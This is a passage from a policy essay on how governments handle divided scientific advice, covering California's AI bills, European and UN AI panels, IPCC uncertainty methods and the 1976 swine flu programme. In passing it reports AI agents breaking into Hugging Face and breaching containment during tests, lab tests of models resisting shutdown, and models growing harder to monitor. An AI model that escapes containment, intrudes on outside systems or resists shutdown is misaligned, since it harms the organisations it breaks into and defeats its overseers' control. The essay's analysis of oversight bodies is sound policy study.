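Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but in his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). He objected mainly to the threshold. A law covering only the most expensive models, he argued, could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. It would also impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used it where mistakes were dangerous. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

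The governor chose Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a study of what should replace the bill. Chayes is the dean of computing at Berkeley. Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, runs the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. Li had been a leading opponent of the bill, while the other two had not been prominent in the debate over it. None of the scientists who had signed the letter led the group, although one of them, Russell, also worked at Berkeley.

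Other contributors shared Li's public position. In 2024 she, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang signed an article, published by Stanford RegLab, arguing that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence. Bommasani became one of the working group's two lead writers, and Liang became a senior adviser. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized five of the article's 17 signatories, including Li and Liang, for leaving out their ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Li had co-founded World Labs, and Liang Together AI. The title page of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists both only under Stanford University. A legislator would want to know about such ties, even though they do not make someone's advice wrong.

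The group consulted its critics. The reviewers of its March 2025 draft included Bengio, Arvind Narayanan, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks. The group then invited wider comment and summarized the criticisms and its changes at the end of the final report. It published no minority report. Reviewers have less power than members because the group can ignore their advice, so the fairest way to judge the selection of members is by the final report.

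### How the report treated disputed risks

The working group relied largely for the state of the science on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, chaired by Bengio. Like that report, it graded risks by the strength of the evidence. It judged the evidence of harm clear and established for scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliability and loss of privacy. The evidence was unclear but growing for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought such harms were decades away and others thought they could come within months, and the group gave no estimate of its own. It advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already made possible.

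The group moved some way towards the bill's supporters by accepting forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. They also wrote that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown in the three months since their draft. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That partly supports a prediction Bengio and his co-signatories had made about the coming year, although none of the disasters the bill was meant to prevent had happened.

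The group recommended measures that would produce better evidence. It said companies should publish their safety practices, whistleblowers and outside testers should have legal protection, and developers should have to report serious incidents, much as airlines do. People can support all of these measures without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. LeCun and Bengio, for example, each have a reason to want the incident reports. LeCun would expect them to show careless engineering, while Bengio would expect them to show misbehavior getting worse as models improve.

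The risk grading has held up well. About a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which provided strong new evidence on both hacking and loss of control. One description of capabilities became outdated sooner. The report said most experts agreed that models could not carry out long projects, such as several days of programming, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents kept a joint operation going for days. A temporary group cannot correct its text, and officials who still rely on the 2025 report will underestimate what agents can do.

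### What entered SB 53

Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and expanded it after the working group reported. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

| Working group's recommendation | SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
| Make companies publish their safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on each new frontier model |
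| Set up incident reporting, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and members of the public may also report them |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Encourage evaluation by third parties | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Keep thresholds up to date | A state department recommends changes every year |

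The new law left out the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the Board of Frontier Models. But its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state did not have to decide how likely such an event is. It requires large developers to explain how they assess the risk and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation.

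SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed this law even though it has much the same kind of size threshold he had criticized in his veto, so the threshold can hardly have been his whole objection. In his defense, misclassifying a model does less damage if the only result is some paperwork for its developer.

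The sequence produced a measure that many people on both sides could accept, but it did not settle the scientific disagreement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta, where LeCun then worked, called it a positive step, though several trade associations opposed it. LeCun still says he has no concerns about extinction, while Bengio has become more alarmed. The compromise postponed their main practical dispute, over whether the state should ever be able to stop a release. If Bengio is right, an incident report may arrive too late to help, though California has lost very little by being cautious if the danger is as remote as LeCun believes.

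The working group's advice was usable, because the governor rejected one bill and then signed another that followed most of the group's recommendations. He had promised to act in any case, so some law might have passed without the group. It is unknown whether the group could have resisted political pressure, because it finished before anyone had reason to attack it. The governor, its patron, did use its work politically when his office announced the report as a contrast to a bill backed by President Trump (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

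### France and Britain choose different scientists

In September 2023 the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up an AI commission under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its 15 members included LeCun; Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral; and Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it. While the commission was at work, the French government and Mistral were both resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. That November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and chose Bengio to chair the scientific report that grew out of it.

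The French commission reported in March 2024. It warned against too much pessimism and too much optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. Most of its 25 recommendations concerned training, research, data, computing power and investment, at a cost of about €5 billion a year for five years. It also proposed a world AI organization to evaluate and supervise AI systems, but loss of control was not one of its main subjects.

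Bengio's group published an interim version two months later. The group treated loss of control as a serious subject, reported that experts disagreed about its likelihood, and found broad agreement that existing systems were not capable of it. This was much milder than what Bengio was saying under his own name. The project's size may partly explain the difference. Bommasani and colleagues describe the next edition as the work of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations.

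The two reports rarely contradict each other. The French commission had to say how France could prosper from AI, and the British project had to say what could go wrong with it. A minister who read only the French report would probably spend the next budget on computing power, while one who read only Bengio's would probably spend it on testing. Each government influenced the advice at least as much by setting the question as by choosing the scientists.

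### The European Union's panel of sixty

The scientific panel set up under the EU's AI Act can send officials a formal warning, and the officials must decide what to do about it. The Californian and French groups did not have this power. The European Commission chose the panel's 60 members from applicants and announced them on 1 June 2026. They serve for two years, and the Commission can reappoint them.

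*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets rules for balancing the panel's membership by nationality and gender. The panel should have one to three members from each participating European country, and when two candidates are equally qualified, the European Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. No rule calls for a balance between scientists who fear loss of control and scientists who dismiss it. The Commission's list of members includes Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who testified to the Senate in September, but not LeCun. According to the University of Cambridge, five members, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong or used to belong to a single research center there. It is hard to say how far the panel leans toward either side, because nobody has surveyed its sixty members and guessing their opinions from their employers is unreliable.

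The conflict rules also limited who could be selected. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excluded anyone working for, or under contract to, a company that provides AI systems. LeCun was still at Meta when applications closed in September 2025, so he could not have joined. Applicants also had to declare their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding from the previous five years, as well as their current investments and the relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes the members' declarations.

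Barring company staff is sensible for a body that may help investigate their employers, but it probably also makes the panel more worried than the profession as a whole. The rule excludes many people in industry while admitting people from safety non-profits. In Severin Field's small survey, people in industry were much more likely than safety researchers to call catastrophic risks overstated.

The panel can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. At least half the members plus one, or 31 of the 60, must approve the alert. The panel sends it with reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Once the Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to act on it or close it. The Office can respond by demanding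 documents, evaluating the model itself or asking for changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

Gathering evidence for an alert may be difficult. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the Commission to demand a company's documents, but the request needs the support of 20 members, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the Commission obtains the documents, only that member and the colleagues appointed to help may read them. Most members voting on a later alert could therefore be relying on a few colleagues' account of the evidence.

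The regulation does not require the panel to record dissent. It requires the panel to write its own voting rules, which may include a "silence procedure" that counts members who do not object as agreeing. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions unless they contain confidential information, but the regulation does not mention vote counts or minority views. An alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 could look unanimous to outsiders, and they might never learn of one that failed by a single vote. The panel could fix this in its own rules.

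So far the AI Office has acted without an alert. It gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about agents that broke into outside organizations during tests, but that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor new models. Afterwards the panel contributed questions to the requests, including how often models had breached containment and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

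The panel first met in person on 23 November, when it was still deciding the scope of its initial work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no qualified alert. It is too early to judge the panel's accuracy, and its questions are the only sign so far that officials use its advice. A legal dispute may matter more than the panel's accuracy or its influence on officials. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not apply to testing, because it exempts research. If they are right, even a unanimous panel could do little about the summer's break-ins, because the agents were being tested at the time.

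## Consensus reports in climate science and in AI

A government can also ask divided scientists to negotiate a text they are willing to issue together. Officials like these consensus reports because one document replaces many contradictory papers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, writes the best-known ones. Two groups now write similar reports on AI, and Yoshua Bengio leads one and co-leads the other.

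### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, its three working groups assess the published studies on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. The 195 member governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, a board of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them. For the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, the Bureau chose 721 of 2,858 nominees. It looked for expertise, but also for a balance of regions and sexes and some newcomers.

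The authors write a first draft, which any expert who registers can comment on, and then a second draft, which also goes to governments. The authors must answer every comment, review editors check the answers, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. The sixth assessment's volume on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments. A scientist whom the Bureau did not select as an author can therefore still criticize the drafts and get a written reply from the authors.

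At the end, government delegates spend about a week approving each volume's short summary for policymakers, line by line. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters. Delegates can soften or delete a finding, but they cannot insert one that the authors reject. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them. A government that still objects can ask the IPCC to record its view. Under IPCC rules, authors should describe scientific disagreements in the text itself.

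When governments approve an IPCC summary word by word, some of its content is lost. In 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international agreements, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut almost 75% of his part of the summary. Almost any sentence about climate treaties was awkward for some government's negotiating position. The delegates left the chapter itself intact, but few ministers read the chapters. In return, the IPCC gets a summary that governments cannot easily disown.

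The IPCC has also survived attacks on its leaders and its membership. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House whether it could have the chair, Robert Watson, replaced, and the next year the United States backed the rival who defeated him. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, but the other governments have continued with the seventh assessment.

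### Words for doubt

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but there is no formula for the combinations in between.

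The grid is useful because it separates two situations that "experts disagree" can describe. Scientists may have plenty of evidence and read it differently, as Yann LeCun and Bengio do with the Hugging Face break-in, or they may have hardly any evidence, as with how quickly superintelligence would change the world. More analysis might help in the first case, but in the second an official can only wait for evidence or act without it.

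When authors have enough evidence to estimate a probability, they can use a second scale.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose, so an event that is very likely is also likely. Confidence and likelihood measure different things. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a thousand times can have very high confidence that the next toss is about as likely as not to come up heads.

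The IPCC's present rules date from 2010. Readers had found errors in its 2007 assessment, the worst of which was a claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, so the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the whole process. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, considered the process successful overall. But it found that the working group on impacts had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them, and that other statements were too vague to test. The committee wanted authors to explain how they arrived at their ratings and to give probabilities only when the evidence was good enough. It also asked review editors to make sure that genuine controversies appeared in the text, and it recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC adopted the next year.

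Readers can misinterpret the scale however carefully authors use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the IPCC* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed volunteers sentences from the 2007 assessment and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers gave less extreme probabilities than the scale specifies, taking "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Giving them the official table made little difference, but putting the numbers beside the words in the sentence helped. Budescu's team later repeated the experiment in 24 countries and found the same pattern, and people's views on climate change affected how they read the words. If a panel on AI told ministers that a catastrophe was "very unlikely", some would probably take that to mean a one-in-four chance and others would think it meant no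 chance at all.

### The ice sheets left out in 2007

The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that sea level in the 2090s would be 18 to 59 centimeters higher than at the end of the twentieth century, depending mostly on emissions. The 2001 assessment had projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimeters by 2100, so a casual reader could conclude that the danger had shrunk.

The projected range of sea-level rise covered the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of glaciers, and melting and snowfall on the surfaces of Greenland and Antarctica. But it left out part of the danger. Ice sheets also slide into the sea, and the sliding can speed up. When the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke apart in 2002, the glaciers behind it accelerated, and satellites showed that glaciers in Greenland were accelerating too. The computer models of the time could not reproduce this acceleration.

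*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), by Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, reconstructs what happened next, partly from interviews with IPCC authors. In 2001 the IPCC had relied on the models when it judged a major loss of ice from West Antarctica very unlikely this century. By the next assessment, many authors no longer trusted the models but could not agree on a replacement. They therefore left the faster flow out of the numbers and assumed that the ice would keep moving at its 1993 to 2003 speeds.

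They did disclose this. The summary explained that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, that its upper end would be 10 to 20 centimeters higher if the flow increased in step with temperature, and that larger values were possible. They refused to name an upper bound. This was honest, but an engineer who needed a worst case for a sea wall could find no number except 59 centimeters. In the Netherlands, much of which is below sea level, a government committee on flood defenses commissioned its own estimates and in 2008 advised planning for a rise of 65 to 130 centimeters by 2100, including the sinking of the land.

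Oppenheimer, a Princeton climate scientist who had worked on the 2007 assessment, criticized it that autumn in *The Limits of Consensus*, written with Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala. They agreed that consensus had been valuable while governments still doubted the basic science, but argued that most governments now accepted it and needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a search for consensus tends to drop. They wanted the IPCC to give more weight to evidence from outside the models, such as past climates and experts' own estimates, and to publish an account of its authors' disagreements.

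The working group had a reasonable defense. It had no published basis for a number, and inventing one could have damaged its credibility. The Himalayan claim, which a different working group included in the same assessment on very poor evidence, shows the worry was justified. But leaving the ice out of the range meant the range was likely to be too low, because faster sliding could mainly push the total up.

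By 2021 the IPCC had found a way to report a poorly understood risk. Its Sixth Assessment Report projected, with medium confidence, a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two meters, and showed this on the chart as a separate dashed line. The higher figure was based partly on a formal survey of ice-sheet experts. A planner can use both figures by building a sea wall for one meter of rise and leaving room to raise it later.

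It is too early to check the forecasts for 2100, but Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) compared the IPCC's sea-level projections from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements. The central projection was a rise of about 8 centimeters, and the sea rose about 9. Part of that accuracy was luck, because the ice sheets, again the weak point, contributed over 2 centimeters more than the IPCC had projected.

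AI forecasting has a problem similar to the one with ice sheets. Most scientists accept the methods for extending the trend in test scores, but they cannot agree on what would happen if AI took over AI research. A report that followed the 2007 approach would publish the trend and mention this feedback loop in a caveat, while one that followed the 2021 approach would give the loop its own line, with a date, a size and the label "low confidence".

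### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's International AI Safety Report has a simpler procedure than the IPCC's. According to the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 writers show early drafts to specialists, then send a complete draft to a panel nominated by governments and international organizations, to a group of senior advisers, and to companies and civil society. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". Governments cannot strike out a sentence, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text.

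The project has written rules for disagreement, which the UK government summarizes in an online notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Under these rules, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, present the debate objectively, and work towards a consensus. If differences remain, they can note dissenting views in the report. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version, has a page headed "Differing views" between Bengio's closing note and the glossary. The 2026 edition has no such heading in its table of contents.

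This need not mean that everyone agreed, because hardly anyone has to endorse the report and so few people need to dissent from it. The government nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, or even of the chair. An official who sees a famous name on the contributors' page can tell that the person had a chance to comment, but not whether they were satisfied.

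The contributors represent a good part of the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear a loss of control, were senior advisers in 2026. So were Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has argued that AI will add little to growth in the next decade. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was one of the writers. Meta was one of the companies that reviewed the draft, but neither LeCun nor Gary Marcus is listed as a contributor or named reviewer. The report therefore gives a better picture of the argument over how fast AI will change society than of the argument over whether present methods can lead to superintelligence.

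Bengio and colleagues describe three paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or stop, for example because developers run short of data or energy, it could continue at the present rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. In the executive summary, they call all three plausible and do not rank them. Bengio explains in his foreword that the team made its scenarios and forecasts more specific by using new work from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

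The writers avoided the mistake of 2007 by including the third path, the extreme case, even though they could not agree on it. But three unranked paths are hard to use. The IPCC has good reason not to put probabilities on its emissions scenarios, because emissions depend on what governments decide, but whether AI research can automate itself is mainly a fact about the technology. A finance minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for the third path would need to know whether the writers thought its chance was nearer 2% or 40%, or at least how far apart their guesses were.

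Officials have still used the report, for instance through the California working group whose advice shaped SB 53, but it has lost some political support. In 2024, the panel of government nominees included an official from the US Department of Commerce. The countries listed for the 2026 panel include China but not the United States, where most leading AI companies are based.

### The United Nations panel

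The United States went further and voted against the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 the American delegate requested a recorded vote on appointing its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favor and 2 against, the other opponent being Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, objecting to the UN's role rather than to anything the panel might find. Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing his links to a large state-owned bank.

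The panel has 40 members, whom the secretary-general recommended from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. Unlike the European Union's panel, the UN panel does not exclude company employees. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, no country has more than two members, and the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". In March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

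The panel deliberately broke with IPCC practice by keeping governments out of its text. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, Bengio mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to separate science from policy completely. Governments discuss what to do about the findings in a parallel forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegates therefore cannot do to the panel what IPCC delegates did to Stavins. The disadvantage is that no government has committed itself to any of the text.

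The panel also worked much faster than the IPCC. Its members met in March and published on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Seven working groups drafted the chapters, and a small editorial group, with volunteers from each working group, handled urgent decisions. The report had nothing like the IPCC's open review, but the panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for later reports.

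Diplomats had noticed that the panel would need rules for disagreement. At the vote in February, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to publish it. At a session in June, the European Union's delegate asked how the panel settles genuine scientific disagreements and how it would show them in its report, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

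Ressa had partly answered before he spoke. She told the delegates that "consensus has a cost," because 40 scientists who must agree will build toward the center, and the most contested findings need the most negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", but that does not quite follow from the need to compromise. If every member must accept each sentence, worried members can block reassuring sentences as easily as relaxed members can block alarming ones. LeCun's view that extinction is nothing to worry about would have had no more chance of getting in than Paul Christiano's 50-50 estimate. Readers can learn from such a text what the members agree on, but not which side gave up more.

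### How often the UN report names a disagreement

In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's members describe their mandate as documenting "consensus and disagreements". They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. The phrase, in which "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous", comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of an earlier UN advisory body. The panel does not reveal which members had reservations or about what.

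The report runs to 58 pages, and on a generous count the panel identifies three specific disagreements in them.

The first concerns jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so some of the gap could come from whom the researchers studied.

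The panel handles forecasts of economic growth much better. It gives estimates ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse. It then explains that the forecasters differ because they make different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and whether new kinds of work appear. A footnote cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained even when everyone assumed the same rate of AI progress. The respondents disagreed mainly about how labor markets would absorb the technology.

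The footnote documents the disagreement as a report should, and is precise enough to contradict Bengio, one of the co-chairs. At the July briefing, he said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different expectations of how AI will develop. According to the footnote, they would still disagree if they had the same expectations. A finance ministry would pay for better AI forecasts if it accepted Bengio's explanation, but would study hiring and retraining if it accepted the footnote's.

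In the remaining case, on elections, the panel describes fake recordings of politicians and a presidential election that Romania's constitutional court annulled. It notes that some experts attribute such events partly to AI while others contest this, but it does not identify the experts on either side or say what evidence would settle the matter.

None of the three is about the speed of AI progress or the loss of control, the two subjects on which senior AI scientists are most famously divided. On speed, the panel writes that the field is advancing towards "self-improving systems" and lists "exponential acceleration of the technology" as a possible long-term development. It mentions "some forecasters" who expect AI-written code to speed up progress, but nobody who doubts it. On control, it states that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking and that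 the gap between capabilities and safeguards may lead to catastrophe. It does not mention LeCun's reply that better engineering would prevent such failures. The panel also gives no level of confidence for any of these findings, so "may" could mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance.

The panel knew about the dispute over the speed of AI progress. At the United Nations briefing, Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau. He said, "There is no evidence for that," but acknowledged that companies' progress could stall the next month. He said others expect the exponential trend to continue, or to accelerate as AI takes over AI research. He called himself agnostic. Governments would have learned more about the state of the science from two sentences like these in the report than from its chart of rising test scores. The members had little time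 and called their report preliminary, so the full report due in 2027 will be a fairer test.

### A chair who has taken a side

Bengio is an obvious target for critics of both AI reports. He has warned for years that AI could escape human control, he runs LawZero, and he now chairs the two main attempts to tell governments what scientists think. A chair can influence a report without falsifying anything, by affecting which topics get a chapter, which drafts go back for more work and which sentence opens the summary.

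Bengio's co-chair, Ressa, is also worried about AI's risks. The press release for the July report quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa as saying that the risks to societies, security and "our species" are too high (United Nations, 2026). An official from a government that doubts these risks would notice that neither co-chair is skeptical of them.

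Officials also cannot treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir belong to the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who follow one another, agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

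Even so, the two texts give little sign that Bengio has imposed his opinions. The interim safety report of 2024 was much milder than his own public statements. The 2026 safety report, on which he has the final word, includes a plateau as one of three plausible paths. The plateau is missing from the 2026 UN report, for which he shares the chair with Ressa and needed the agreement of 38 other people. Haste and the negotiations that Ressa described seem likelier causes of the omission than Bengio's own views.

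Some readers will distrust the reports anyway, and recording disagreement better would do more to gain their trust than choosing a more neutral chair. Nearly everyone who knows enough to chair such a report has an opinion. The IPCC gives each working group two co-chairs, normally one from a developed and one from a developing country, because climate negotiations divide along that line. A report on AI could choose co-chairs from opposing sides of the scientific dispute, such as Bengio and Narayanan. If that is not possible, the chair could ask a named skeptic to write the skeptical paragraph.

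### Annual reports on a faster technology

Both AI reports come out about once a year, far more often than the IPCC's, and they still lag. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the doubling time is T months, the length grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/T),

which is 8 for T = 4 and about 3.3 for T = 7. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. On the same trend, the right figure a year later would lie between about an hour and forty minutes and four hours. With a new assessment only every six years, as in climate science, the figure would be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand before anyone replaced it.

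While capabilities are rising, an old report understates them, so officials who rely on it will prepare for weaker systems than the ones they face. New events can also make a report out of date soon after it is published. The UN panel's report, published on 1 July, used data up to May and cited laboratory tests as evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown. By the end of the month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

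More frequent reports would help with this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that each working group publish a report and an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. Bengio's team issued two short updates, in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions of its report. The UN panel may publish thematic briefs at any time. Its proposed subjects so far include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not the speed of AI progress or loss of control, although the panel describes the list as open.

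But a faster schedule leaves less time for review, and the thousands of review comments the IPCC receives are one reason its chapters are hard to fault. A report could update the two kinds of content on different schedules. Test scores and incidents go out of date within months, and a small staff could update them without asking 40 people to agree on each one. The reasons scientists disagree change much more slowly. LeCun and Bengio have been making roughly the same arguments about control since 2023, and a careful account of those arguments from that year would still be useful to a minister today.

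## Epidemic advice given as one agreed line

In an epidemic, a government may need an answer from divided scientists within days. Its standing experts then have little time to argue and a strong incentive to offer one position that ministers can act on. The United States in 1976 and Britain in 2020 both took advice this way. In both cases investigators later read the files and questioned the people involved, so the public knows a good deal about what the agreed advice left out.

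### A vaccine for every American

In early 1976 an unfamiliar flu virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It made thirteen ill, killing one, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. The virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 probably had no immunity to it. Investigators searched for other human outbreaks but found none.

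On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infections. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) at the request of the next health secretary, and reconstructed the meeting from interviews and documents. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Nobody asked them for a figure and they didn't volunteer one. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible, that companies should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

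The gap between 2% and 20% mattered. Suppose that vaccinating everyone at once does harm H through side effects, whether or not a pandemic comes. Waiting for a second outbreak avoids this harm if none comes, but if one does, the late start causes an extra loss L. With p as the chance of a pandemic, vaccinating at once does less harm on average only if

L / H > (1 − p) / p.

The right-hand side is 4 when p is 20% and 49 when p is 2%. If starting late would do ten times as much harm as the side effects, an adviser who puts p at 20% should want to vaccinate at once and one who puts it at 2% should want to wait, though both could agree that a pandemic was possible.

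Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, came closest to raising this at the meeting. He asked at what point in the disease's spread and in the preparations the government would switch from planning to vaccinate everyone to storing the vaccine. A *New York Times* reporter who was there remembered that nobody answered him. Alexander was a mild man, and other members barely recalled the question.

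David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and calling the choice "go or no go". Manufacturers needed a quick decision on whether to produce the vaccine, because they grew it in fertilized eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters. The decision to inject it could have waited months, but Sencer put both decisions under the same two-week deadline. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him the probability was "unknown". Mathews took this to mean that it was above zero and that no politician could refuse to act. The same day, he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and, according to projections, kill a million Americans. Five days earlier, most of the experts had privately thought the odds were at least four to one against any pandemic.

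President Gerald Ford tried to find out whether scientists disagreed. On 24 March he brought a group of them to the White House, including the rival polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, but Alexander was not on the list. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and got a long silence. He offered to hear doubts privately in the Oval Office, and then announced the program with Salk and Sabin beside him. Several guests had assumed that he had already decided. One later regretted not telling him to hold off on immunization until the threat was real. The public heard about dissent anyway, in a less useful form, when CBS reported that evening that some doctors and health officials thought the program premature but were afraid to say so openly.

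Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. Officials suspended it on 16 December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in vaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the 1976 excess at about ten cases per million vaccinations, which implies at least 400 extra cases. The pandemic never came, and in February 1977 the new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

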